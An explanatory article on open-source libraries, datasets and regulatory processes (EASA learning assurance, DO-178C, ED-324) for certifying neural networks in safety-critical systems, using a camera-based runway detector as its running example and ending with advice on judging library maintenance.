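# Open-source toolkits and datasets for dependable deep learning, and what separates research code from certified industrial use

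## What the toolkits and datasets are for

Dependable deep learning is the work of building neural networks whose behaviour an engineer can justify well enough for uses where failure causes serious harm, such as landing an aircraft or reading a medical scan. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. A training program adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs match a set of examples. Research groups have released free software and data to help engineers justify a network's behaviour. Some of this software searches for small changes to an image that make a network fail, some attaches a margin of error to each prediction, and some converts a finished network into code for an aircraft's computer. Engineers need this help because the usual way of showing that software is safe does not work for a trained network.

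### How engineers justify ordinary software

DO-178C is the main software standard in civil aviation. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and it requires more evidence at the higher levels. Much of that evidence concerns traceability. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the test results.

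For example, if software must sound a warning when an aircraft descends below a certain height with its wheels up, a reviewer can point to the few lines of code that compare the height with the limit, and to the test that flies a simulated aircraft below that limit. The reviewer can also ask which requirement any line of code serves, and a line that serves none should not be there.

DO-178C also calls for a check on the tests, known as structural coverage. Engineers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the code executed. The simplest measure counts statements, and stricter ones count the branches taken and the conditions that decide them. If no test reaches a piece of code, either the requirements or tests are incomplete, or the software contains a function that nobody asked for. Carmakers follow a similar process under ISO 26262, the safety standard for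 electronics in cars. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a largely French industrial working group, describes the standard as based on successive levels of traced requirements, with tests at each level.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

An image network may hold millions of weights, and different subsets of them affect the output for different images, so nobody can trace what a single weight does. The weights come from the training images, whereas the constants in a flight controller come from physics or from a requirement. Durand and colleagues argue that an engineer would have to connect the data to a requirement before connecting a weight to it. The network's middle layers are no easier to review, since they often compute quantities that match nothing in the requirements document. Delseny and colleagues say more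 generally that data determine how a machine-learning component behaves, as instructions do for classical software.

Code coverage also fails, because an engineer can meet the objective and learn nothing about how the network behaves. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplications and additions, with hardly any branches. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. Any unwanted behaviour comes from the weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

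How much this gap matters depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues propose treating the trained network as a set of "low-level requirements", the detailed design from which programmers write code. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so they conclude that a low-criticality network can meet the existing rules. Their argument does not extend to level C. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at Xwing, a US company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, ran a hazard analysis for a network that detects runways. They arrived at level C, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, so the gap does matter for a runway detector.

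The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with learning assurance, which consists of planned activities that justify confidence in the data and the training process as well as the code. Most of the definitions below come from Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024). EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03 for comment.

### A camera system for landing

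A system that guides an aircraft to a runway by camera is a good running example because researchers have published data, models and tools for it. Airliners can already land automatically, but according to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the existing equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour. Airports therefore keep it for bad weather. A camera could also offer guidance on ordinary approaches, which would matter most if airliners one day fly with a single pilot.

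*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) describes a three-stage design taken from the company Daedalean. A first network looks at the whole image and draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's four corners and edge lines in the crop. The third stage uses geometry, with no learning, to compute the aircraft's position and orientation (its pose) from the corners and the known properties of the camera.

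EASA's concept paper describes a similar system that uses neural networks only to detect the runway and extract its geometry from the cropped image. Conventional software does the tracking, filtering and monitoring. In Xwing's version, a health monitor checks, among other things, whether the corners form a plausible runway and whether the estimated position has jumped since the last frame.

This division confines the traceability problem to two components, but their errors can still spread to later stages. If the first network draws a box that cuts off a corner of the runway, the second cannot find that corner. Ducoffe and colleagues also list sensitivity in position estimation among the drawbacks of describing a runway by its corners. A guarantee about one stage therefore does not ensure that the aircraft's estimated position is correct.

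### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the designers' statement of where a camera system should work, since none works everywhere. EASA defines the ODD for the component that contains the network, as a set of operating parameters with the range and distribution of each. A broader "operational domain" covers the whole system. For the landing camera, the operational domain includes altitude and weather, and the ODD adds image brightness and contrast, which matter only to the network.

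Bougacha and colleagues give a concrete ODD for their runway detector. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres from the landing threshold, where the usable runway begins, and within 3° of the centreline. The weather is good and the runway has the standard striped threshold markings. Some ranges depend on others. The aircraft may roll by up to 30° in the farthest segment of the approach, but only by 15° from 4,500 metres and 10° inside 2,500 metres. EASA's definition allows for such dependencies, and without them the ODD would include steep banks close to the ground, which no airliner should fly.

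The ODD determines which images the engineers collect, which tests count and what the system should check for in flight. The engineers can also adjust it. In a worked example, Durand and colleagues estimated their detector's failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, nearly sixty times the permitted figure. They had stopped the estimation early to show what an applicant does after a failed result. One remedy they offer is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the target, although the pilot then gets guidance later.

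According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA requires developers to define an ODD but gives them no further guidance on how to do it. The paper proposes a tabular language for writing the definition.

### The properties the tools address

Robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct when its input changes in a specified way. If slight sensor noise makes the box around the runway jump to a nearby road, the detector is not robust to noise. EASA uses the word more widely, for keeping up performance under all foreseeable conditions, and has a separate term, stability, for the narrower property that many tools measure:

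‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an image, x′ an altered copy and f the network. If the two images differ by less than δ, the outputs differ by less than ε. Stability does not require the output to be correct, so a detector that puts the runway in the same wrong field whatever the noise is still stable. Engineers can test or prove stability for either network. Bougacha and colleagues cite work by Kouvaros and colleagues that applied formal proof to the kind of network used in the second stage.

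Uncertainty tools estimate how far off a prediction might be. For example, the first stage could output a slightly larger box that contains the whole runway in 95% of images. The main technique in the open libraries is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out labelled examples to decide how much larger the box should be. Uncertainty matters at every stage, including the geometric one, because the pilot or autopilot needs a margin on the aircraft's position.

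A network will also produce an answer for an image unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag such images, and in the landing system it should run before anyone relies on the first box. An unfamiliar image is not necessarily outside the ODD. EASA uses "outlier" for data beyond the range of a stated parameter, such as an approach from 8,000 metres. It uses "novelty" for data that satisfy every stated parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the engineers had included one more. De-icing fluid smeared across the lens is a novelty if no parameter covers the state of the lens. A range check catches the long approach, but only some form of OOD detection might catch the smeared lens.

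Explanation means giving a person understandable and reliable information about how the network reached its output. An attribution map, which colours each pixel by its estimated contribution, might show that the detector relies on a taxiway beside the runway and hardly uses the runway markings. Whether such explanations count towards certification is disputed. EASA calls explainability a key property for any safety-related AI system. Durand and colleagues consider it useful for debugging but unnecessary for the certification argument. They think that argument should rest on the measured performance of the finished system, as it does for hardware. If they are right, explanation libraries help developers debug but produce no assurance evidence.

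Data quality covers both the labels and the choice of images. A training set has a labelling problem if someone has marked the wrong corner on every fiftieth runway. It is unrepresentative if its main characteristics are not distributed as they will be in service, for example because nearly all its runways are in dry, sunny places. These faults affect both networks and any test result computed on the same data.

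### Libraries, datasets, benchmarks and research code

Researchers call several different kinds of release "tools". A library, or toolkit, is reusable software that applies a family of methods to the user's own network. A dataset is a collection of examples, usually with labels, and does not define a test by itself. A benchmark fixes the data, the task and the score so that people can compare networks fairly. LARD 2.0 is both a dataset and a benchmark, since Bougacha and colleagues published runway images along with a scoring rule and trained detectors as baselines. Code released with a single paper is meant to reproduce that paper's results, and its authors may never have run it on anything else. Papers often come with no code at all. Bougacha and colleagues note that most earlier papers on vision-based landing released neither their programs nor their weights.

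The table groups the libraries by what an engineer gets from them. Many come from Toulouse, where the research institute ANITI keeps a catalogue of its open-source software. Five of the libraries and the LARD dataset come from IRT Saint Exupéry's DEEL project, a French-Canadian programme that became part of ANITI.

| Tool family | What the engineer gets | Open-source libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | Altered inputs that make the network fail | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox; Foolbox |
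| Robust training | A network less sensitive to change | Deel-Lip (limits how fast the output can change); SKWDRO (guards against shifts in the data) |
| Formal verification | Proved limits on the output for a range of inputs | Decomon (upper and lower bounds); Marabou (a proof or a counterexample) |
| Uncertainty | Sets or intervals that contain the truth at a chosen rate | Puncc; MAPIE |
| OOD detection | A score for how unfamiliar an input is | Oodeel; PyTorch-OOD |
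| Explanation | Attribution maps and "what if" tests | Xplique; Captum; GEMS.AI (stresses chosen variables and records the reaction) |
| Data quality | Training examples that look mislabelled or unusually influential | Influenciae; Cleanlab |
| Embedded code | A program for the target computer | ACETONE (C code with a guaranteed worst-case running time); Apache TVM (a compiler for trained networks) |

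Some libraries in the table may not fit the landing system without changes. For example, ANITI describes Oodeel as a tool for image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole picture, but the first landing network outputs boxes and the second outputs corners. ACETONE is the only entry in ANITI's catalogue whose description mentions avionics certification as an aim.

An engineer might run Decomon on the corner-finding network and obtain bounds for ten thousand images. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that an authority ask whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, and how it connects to the safety assessment. The bounds do not settle either question. They also do not show that the images represent the ODD, that the code on the aircraft still computes what the analysed network computed,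 or that anyone has checked Decomon itself, which aviation calls tool qualification. A result from such a tool therefore needs further support before an authority will accept it as evidence.

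## Working out what evidence the regulator will ask for

The engineer should first list the claims that the evidence must support, because these determine which tools are worth running. The regulator's process then sets the stages at which the engineer must support those claims.

### From a hazard to a list of claims

The list starts with the aircraft and works down to the network. Engineers ask what happens if the landing system fails and how bad that would be, and the answer fixes the assurance level. For Xwing's runway detector the result was level C, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The engineers then divide that allowance among the parts of the system. If a failure in any of the three stages makes the whole system fail, then

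P(system fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the failure probabilities of the box, the corners and the geometry. The inequality holds even when failures are related, which matters here because both networks see the same picture. An engineer might allow 4 × 10⁻⁵ for each network and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the geometry. The main claim about the first network would then be that, within the ODD, its box cuts off part of the runway in at most 4 approaches out of 100,000.

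Other claims have to support that one. The images used to measure the failure rate must represent the ODD, slight noise must not move the box far, and the system must detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for. The aircraft's computer must also produce the same boxes as the network the engineers tested.

The assurance level also decides whether any route to approval exists. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the European and American approaches from the viewpoint of three manufacturers, Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They report that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B. An applicant also cannot lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system. The runway detector, at level C, is therefore at the highest level EASA currently allows.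 A version that landed an airliner in fog with no other guidance would probably rank higher, and under this policy it could not be approved, whatever evidence the tools produced.

EASA separately classifies systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention. A camera system that displays guidance to the pilot is Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft while the pilot supervises is Level 2. Level 2 adds requirements for how the crew and the system work together, whatever the assurance level.

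### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw a project as a V. The left arm runs down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the learned component, making a W. Engineers still carry out ordinary system development around it, writing requirements for the network at the start and testing the whole landing system at the end.

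**Data management.** Engineers turn the ODD into requirements on the data, then collect, label and check the images. They divide them into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and a test set that they keep aside. Bezzecchi and colleagues point to EASA's objectives DM-07 and DM-08 for verifying that the data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. For the landing camera, an engineer might have to show that the test set contains steep banks from the far part of the approach. The sets must also be independent, because a network tested on an airport it trained on may have learned only that airport.

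Before training, the engineers choose the kind of network and decide how they will measure its performance. They record every data preparation step and training run so that an auditor can trace how each version was produced. Objective LM-03 requires them to qualify the training software only if they want credit for the training process, that is, if they argue that the process reliably produces a good network. EASA prefers applicants to rely on such credit as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished, frozen network. This helps users of open-source frameworks, few of whom could qualify a whole training environment.

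To verify the trained model, engineers measure its performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions (LM-02 and LM-05). They also examine how it responds to small disturbances and adverse conditions. LM-04 also requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation, which is the network's ability to maintain its performance on images not used in training. Such a bound might be, for example, a failure rate in service below 10⁻⁴ per approach, with 95% confidence.

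A bound that tight takes a lot of data. Suppose the engineers test a frozen detector on n independent approaches and see no failures. They can state the bound once (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ falls to 0.05, which takes about 30,000 approaches. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose statistical bound, gives for the same spotless record

failure rate ≤ √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

and reaching 10⁻⁴ that way takes about 150 million approaches. Both calculations are valid, so the choice of method changes the size of the test campaign five-thousandfold. Successive frames from one approach look much alike and do not count as independent tests. Bounds computed from the training images are usually looser still, because they have to allow for all the networks that training might have produced.

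**Implementation.** The trained network usually needs changes before it can run on an aircraft's computer. Engineers may store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, or convert it from one file format to another. LM-06 requires them to document these changes and show that the network's behaviour does not degrade as a result. From this stage on, the existing standards for airborne software and hardware apply to the code and processor.

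The engineers then test the network on the flight computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that examining the software and hardware separately cannot establish that the installed network still matches the trained one. The engineers have to assess this after integration, for example by running the test images on the flight computer and comparing the boxes with those from the original network. If they later change the processor, they must analyse which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval does not automatically apply to the new one.

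Evidence gathering continues after the system enters service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as expecting organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. For instance, an airline could log how often the estimated position disagrees with satellite navigation.

### Matching objectives to tools

The table sets the main objectives beside the tool families introduced earlier. The last column lists what the engineer still has to supply.

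| Objective | Tool family | What the tool delivers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, accurate and representative data (DM-07, DM-08) | Data quality | A list of images that look mislabelled or unusually influential | An argument that the images cover the whole ODD, including rare combinations of conditions |
| Measured performance on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Public datasets and benchmarks | Scores that others can reproduce | A link between the score and the permitted failure rate per approach |
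| Quantified generalisation bounds (LM-04) | Uncertainty | Boxes or intervals that contain the truth at a chosen average rate | A bound for each part of the ODD, and agreement with the authority on how to compute it |
| Stability under small input changes | Robustness testing; robust training; formal verification | Images that cause failures, a less sensitive network, or proved limits around chosen images | Results for images nobody analysed, and a link between the mathematical change and real haze or glare |
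| Safe behaviour outside the ODD | OOD detection | A score for how unfamiliar each image is | A threshold with a known rate of misses and false alarms |
| Explanations for developers and pilots | Explanation | Attribution maps | Evidence that a map reflects what the network computed, and that a pilot could use it in time |
| No loss of behaviour in conversion (LM-06) | Embedded code | A program for the target computer | Evidence that the program computes the same function as the tested network |
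| A traceable history for each version | None of these families | Nothing | Controlled records of data, settings and training runs |

Some of the gaps are mathematical. For example, a proof about ten thousand images does not cover the next image, however carefully the engineer runs the tool. Other gaps are organisational, and a company with good record-keeping can close them without any research. For every row, the authority will also want to know whether it can trust the tool. EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

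### The state of the rules in December 2026

EASA has no finished general rules for machine learning in aircraft. It handles applications through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the standing rules do not cover. In April 2022 it issued one for machine-learning systems, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency bases the detailed requirements for each project on the objectives in its concept papers. An applicant today should therefore treat those papers as the working list of demands, even though they are only guidance.

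EASA published its first proposal for permanent rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as a set of general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal sets limits that suit a runway detector reasonably well. EASA told Halldale that it will initially cap how critical an AI system may be and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

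The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules on explanation than EASA does. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude any deep network that reads camera images. EASA requires a level of explanation that fits the situation, with extra safety measures where full insight is not possible.

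On 3 June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA lists reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems among the additions. These make little difference to a detector that learns from labelled images and advises a pilot.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is the work of a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, which has worked on machine learning since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target. By the time of the presentation, a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists ED-324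 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The companion report of worked use cases, intended to show engineers how to apply the standard, has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. A landing camera fits this scope, but its developers will need other guidance on risks such as someone tampering with the training images or a pilot trusting the display too much. The draft groups networks with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", so the code that crops and resizes the runway image would come under the same assurance process as the network.

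Unlike EASA, which wrote general guidance before turning to product approvals, the FAA works from individual applications and plans to standardise later. It records what it agrees with an applicant in an issue paper. The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for a network's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to input changes, among other characteristics, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. Uncertainty and robustness libraries produce such numbers, so their output may fit an American application more directly. But the FAA wants the numbers for the system on the aircraft, and most of these libraries analyse the network on a workstation.

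### Cars, general standards and the EU AI Act

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. Like EASA's process, it covers the data as well as the model and calls for the developer to assemble an argument that the result is safe. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later convert or withdraw.

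The ISO/IEC 24029 series is narrower and applies to any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks and divides them into statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. An engineer who runs Decomon or Marabou on the corner-finding network could follow Part 2 when stating the property, the range of inputs and the result. The series does not specify how much robustness a runway detector needs. The safety analysis has to determine that.

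The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Engineers should check the dates in the current consolidated text.

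These dates matter less to an aircraft maker, because the Act does not apply its high-risk duties directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act. The Act treats cars and trains similarly, through their own legislation. In the text adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties applied directly to medical devices, so the maker of a scan-reading network had to plan for both the Act and the medical device rules.

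### Whether regulators should name accepted methods now

EASA's objectives mostly state what an applicant must show without specifying the method. Under LM-04, for example, 30,000 test approaches and 150 million could both correspond to a valid bound. An engineer who guesses wrong may find out only when the authority reviews the evidence, after the company has paid for the flights. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that if the American and European authorities want different evidence, companies may have to do the work twice, which could make some products uneconomic.

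Regulators have reason to wait because many of the methods are new, and a method written into a rule is hard to remove. For example, Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. If a regulator had hurriedly adapted code coverage to count neurons instead of lines of code, applicants would now be producing worthless reports. EASA has asked for ED-324 to reflect a wide range of practices and experience from several use cases, which is another reason not to settle on one method early.

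EASA has tried to narrow the gap through research. Its Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) ran for two years with EU funding. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which makes software for validating neural networks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announces the final report, gives the aim as finding concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The contractors studied how to show that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. They assessed methods on aviation use cases and proposed a generic development pipeline that follows the W. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* includes a grid for selecting data-quality methods. The grid helps an engineer make a defensible choice, but it does not commit EASA to accepting the result.

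While the techniques are changing, it seems better to agree on methods for one use at a time. The FAA did this with Collins Aerospace for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results, and the two sides agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the rules. An agreement like this can specify a method without imposing it on everyone else. But it helps other companies only if they can read it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses. Runway detection would be a good candidate, because anyone could try a proposed method on the open data and models.

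### Machine-learning products certified so far

Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) is the clearest example of an approved product. It warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the remaining runway. ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, announced a special condition for it in December 2025. The system uses multi-layer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with weights frozen before use. ANAC classes it as Level 1 AI because it only issues warnings and cannot operate the controls.

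EASA approved ROAAS, a runway-overrun alerting system, for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners in July 2026 (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, 2026). This was probably EASA's first approval of a product containing a neural network. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first application, ahead of traffic detection. Some doubt remains because the news of the European approval did not mention neural networks. ANAC's announcement also did not name the aircraft, and AVweb's *Praetor 600E Receives Triple Certification* lists a ROAAS on an Embraer business jet too. ANAC's announcement gave no assurance level.

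The traffic detection system is more like the landing camera, because it finds other aircraft in video. Daedalean developed two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, and sought level C approval from both EASA and the FAA. AIN (2025) reported in June that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. In October AOPA, the US pilots' association, still described PilotEye as going through certification. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said certification might come early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. No approval appears to have been announced by early December 2026. For the Collins altitude adviser, at level D, the FAA has approved the method of compliance, a step that comes before approving a product.

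ROAAS is only a partial precedent for a runway detector. Its calculation depends on a few quantities, such as speed, weight, flap setting, braking capacity and the state of the runway. Engineers can vary these systematically and compare the network's answers with a conventional calculation of stopping distance. The Collins network also replaces a slower algorithm that can supply the right answer for any input. But a landing-camera image has millions of pixel values, and no formula gives the correct runway corners, so engineers depend on labelled images and have to justify their choice of images.

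## Choosing a library and checking that it is maintained

Once the engineer knows which claims need support, they can choose a library from the right tool family. The library has to suit the task and keep working for as long as the aircraft programme needs it. If a team tests its runway detector for robustness in 2027 and the manufacturer replaces the flight computer in 2033, the team may have to repeat the tests with a library written for versions of Python that nobody supports any more. Before relying on a library, the engineer should therefore find out who maintains it and how long that work will be funded.

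### Who makes the tools

The DEEL project, which made Puncc, Xplique, Deel-Lip, Oodeel and Influenciae, has teams in Toulouse and Montreal. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, it has a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. Its first phase, from 2018 to 2023, produced over 80 publications and eight libraries, six of them open source. The second phase began in January 2024 and lasts four years, so the current funding should run out around the end of 2027.

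DEEL puts researchers and engineers from its partner companies in the same building, so those engineers can question the inventor of a method in person. It also made over 100 deliveries to those companies in the first phase. Other users have to rely on the code and any material that explains it. For Xplique, ANITI's catalogue links to a recorded webinar, slides and tutorials.

Confiance.ai was a French government programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. Its founders included Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault and Valeo. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes an engineering method that covers a system's whole life, with software for the separate steps. The programme's catalogue sorts this software into nine groups, such as data management, robustness and uncertainty. Mangeant's *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles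 critiques* (2025) counts more than 50 software components, more than 130 guides and 13 industrial use cases. The catalogue includes Puncc and MOODD, which alters images to measure how much a network's performance drops under a particular ODD condition, such as haze or low sun for a runway detector.

The components differ widely in maturity. IRT SystemX, the research institute that led the programme, places TADkit at technology readiness level 3, roughly an experimental proof of concept on the usual nine-level scale. TADkit is a toolbox for finding anomalies in sensor readings over time. Another component, NeuralDE, is already in production at Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases. It removes raindrops and snowflakes from camera images before a network counts the bottles in an outdoor yard, and it halved the counting error at night. A wrong count only costs Air Liquide some money, so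 this deployment is only weak evidence that the software is ready for an aircraft, where a wrong runway position could kill people.

The research programme has ended, but its catalogue still has an owner. In September 2025 the programme's backers founded the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit in Brussels, to look after the results. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports more than 30 member organisations and about 30 open-source product releases during the preparatory year. The association offers expert support and training, and its members share the cost of maintenance.

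SAFEXPLAIN was a smaller, EU-funded project with six partners. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated it for three years from October 2022. Its aim, according to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's official report to March 2024, was to develop machine-learning software on the same safety principles as the other software in a critical system. The partners defined a safety process for this and prepared test cases from cars, trains and space. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the public demonstration of their open platform, which they released in July 2025.

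The project's library is EXPLib, written mainly by the Swedish research institute RISE. It packages existing explanation methods and, unlike most libraries, adds guidance on using their output at each stage of a functional safety process. But its page lists no published releases, so an engineer who adopts it has to pick a snapshot of the developers' working code. RISE also warns that EXPLib installs many other open-source packages, each with its own licence, stability and security.

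IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and in June 2020 handed it to LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) report in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* that ART reached LF AI & Data's "graduated" stage in February 2022, and they count 109 contributors, 74 attacks and 37 defences. With a foundation as host, other contributors could carry on under the same name if IBM lost interest, but this does not ensure that anyone will do the work. By January 2026, the maintainers had closed 296 of the changes proposed in 2021 but only 60 of those proposed in 2024.

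### How long robustness tools stay under development

The same paper, from August 2026, is the best available evidence on how long such tools last. Owotogbe and colleagues began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They then searched GitHub for 43 terms taken from these tools' documentation and code, and found 334 more candidates. They kept those that offered reusable, documented software for assessing robustness under a recognised open-source licence. Only 17 passed, bringing the total to 28 tools. The 317 rejects included tutorials, loose collections of scripts and code for reproducing a single paper. An engineer who searches GitHub by keyword can expect about one in twenty results to be a usable library.

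The researchers then called a tool active if its main branch had received at least one commit (a saved change to the code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owners of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived it, which makes the code read-only.

The five active tools were ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. The last three are for malware detectors and language models, so of the 28 tools, an engineer working on a runway detector has two actively developed ones to choose from. Foolbox, probably the best-known alternative to ART for images, received its last commit in 2024.

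The researchers estimated how long development lasts with the Kaplan-Meier method, which accounts for tools that are still active and whose final lifespan is still unknown. They left out PromptBench and found a median of 40.6 months from the first commit to inactivity. About 92% of tools were still active after one year and 30% after five. These figures count a tool as active until 180 days after its last commit. One passage in the paper gives a median of 34.7 months, with 25.5% active after five years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter one probably measures the time to the last commit.

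Both medians are close to the length of a doctorate or a research grant. The researchers suggest that development of some tools depends on a publication or a funding cycle, but they did not test this. Of the 28 tools, 20 have an associated research paper. The estimates beyond about five years are very uncertain because the calculation includes only 27 tools.

Popularity was a poor guide to maintenance. CleverHans had over 6,400 GitHub stars (user bookmarks), more than any other tool in the study. It gained 221 stars in 2025 even though its last commit was in 2023. The number of forks, the copies that users make to modify a project, did not differ significantly between active and inactive tools.

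An inactive tool may still be usable. AutoAttack, for example, is a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use as a standard test. Its last commit also dates from 2023, but a standard test should not change much. Developers of a seemingly inactive tool may also be working on a branch or a private copy that the study did not count. Conversely, correcting a single spelling mistake is enough for a tool to count as active.

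An idle library is most likely to fail when the software around it changes. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' problem reports and proposed changes for words connected with maintenance. They found 320 that mentioned an API, the set of functions through which one program calls another, and 104 that mentioned deprecation, the withdrawal of old functions. Maintainers closed half of the API items within five days, but a few took so much longer that the average was 54 days. An engineer who relies on someone else to make a library work with a new framework could therefore wait a week or most of a year.

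### A selection procedure

The engineer can carry out most of the following checks in a day or two, before writing any code that depends on the library.

| What to check | Where to look | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Licence files of the library and of every package it installs | Permission to use and modify the code, and to distribute it if any of it will fly |
| Supported frameworks | Installation notes and open problem reports | A version that runs with the framework in which the team built its network |
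| Release history | The package index | Dated releases, with notes on what changed |
| Number of maintainers | Commits over the past two years | At least two people, preferably with different employers |
| Tests | The test folder, run on the team's own computer | Tests that compare results with known answers |
| Pinned versions | The team's own records | The exact release of the library and of everything it depends on, stored in-house |
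| Takeover plan | The team's own budget | Someone who can repair the code, or another library that could replace it |

The licence matters most when a company distributes the code. Puncc and Xplique use the MIT licence, which lets a manufacturer build the code into a closed product as long as it keeps the copyright notice. EXPLib uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the whole program's source under the same terms. This requirement doesn't affect a team that only runs EXPLib on its own workstations, but it would apply if part of the library were included in software delivered with an aircraft.

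A published library's results may not match its documentation. *Orthogonium* is a DEEL library of building blocks for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. Its developers tested these blocks rigorously and found critical errors in existing implementations. Someone who trained a network with a faulty block might have reported a guarantee that did not hold. A team can check for such errors by trying each tool on a problem with a known answer. For example, it can generate artificial data, use an uncertainty library to compute intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and count how often they do.

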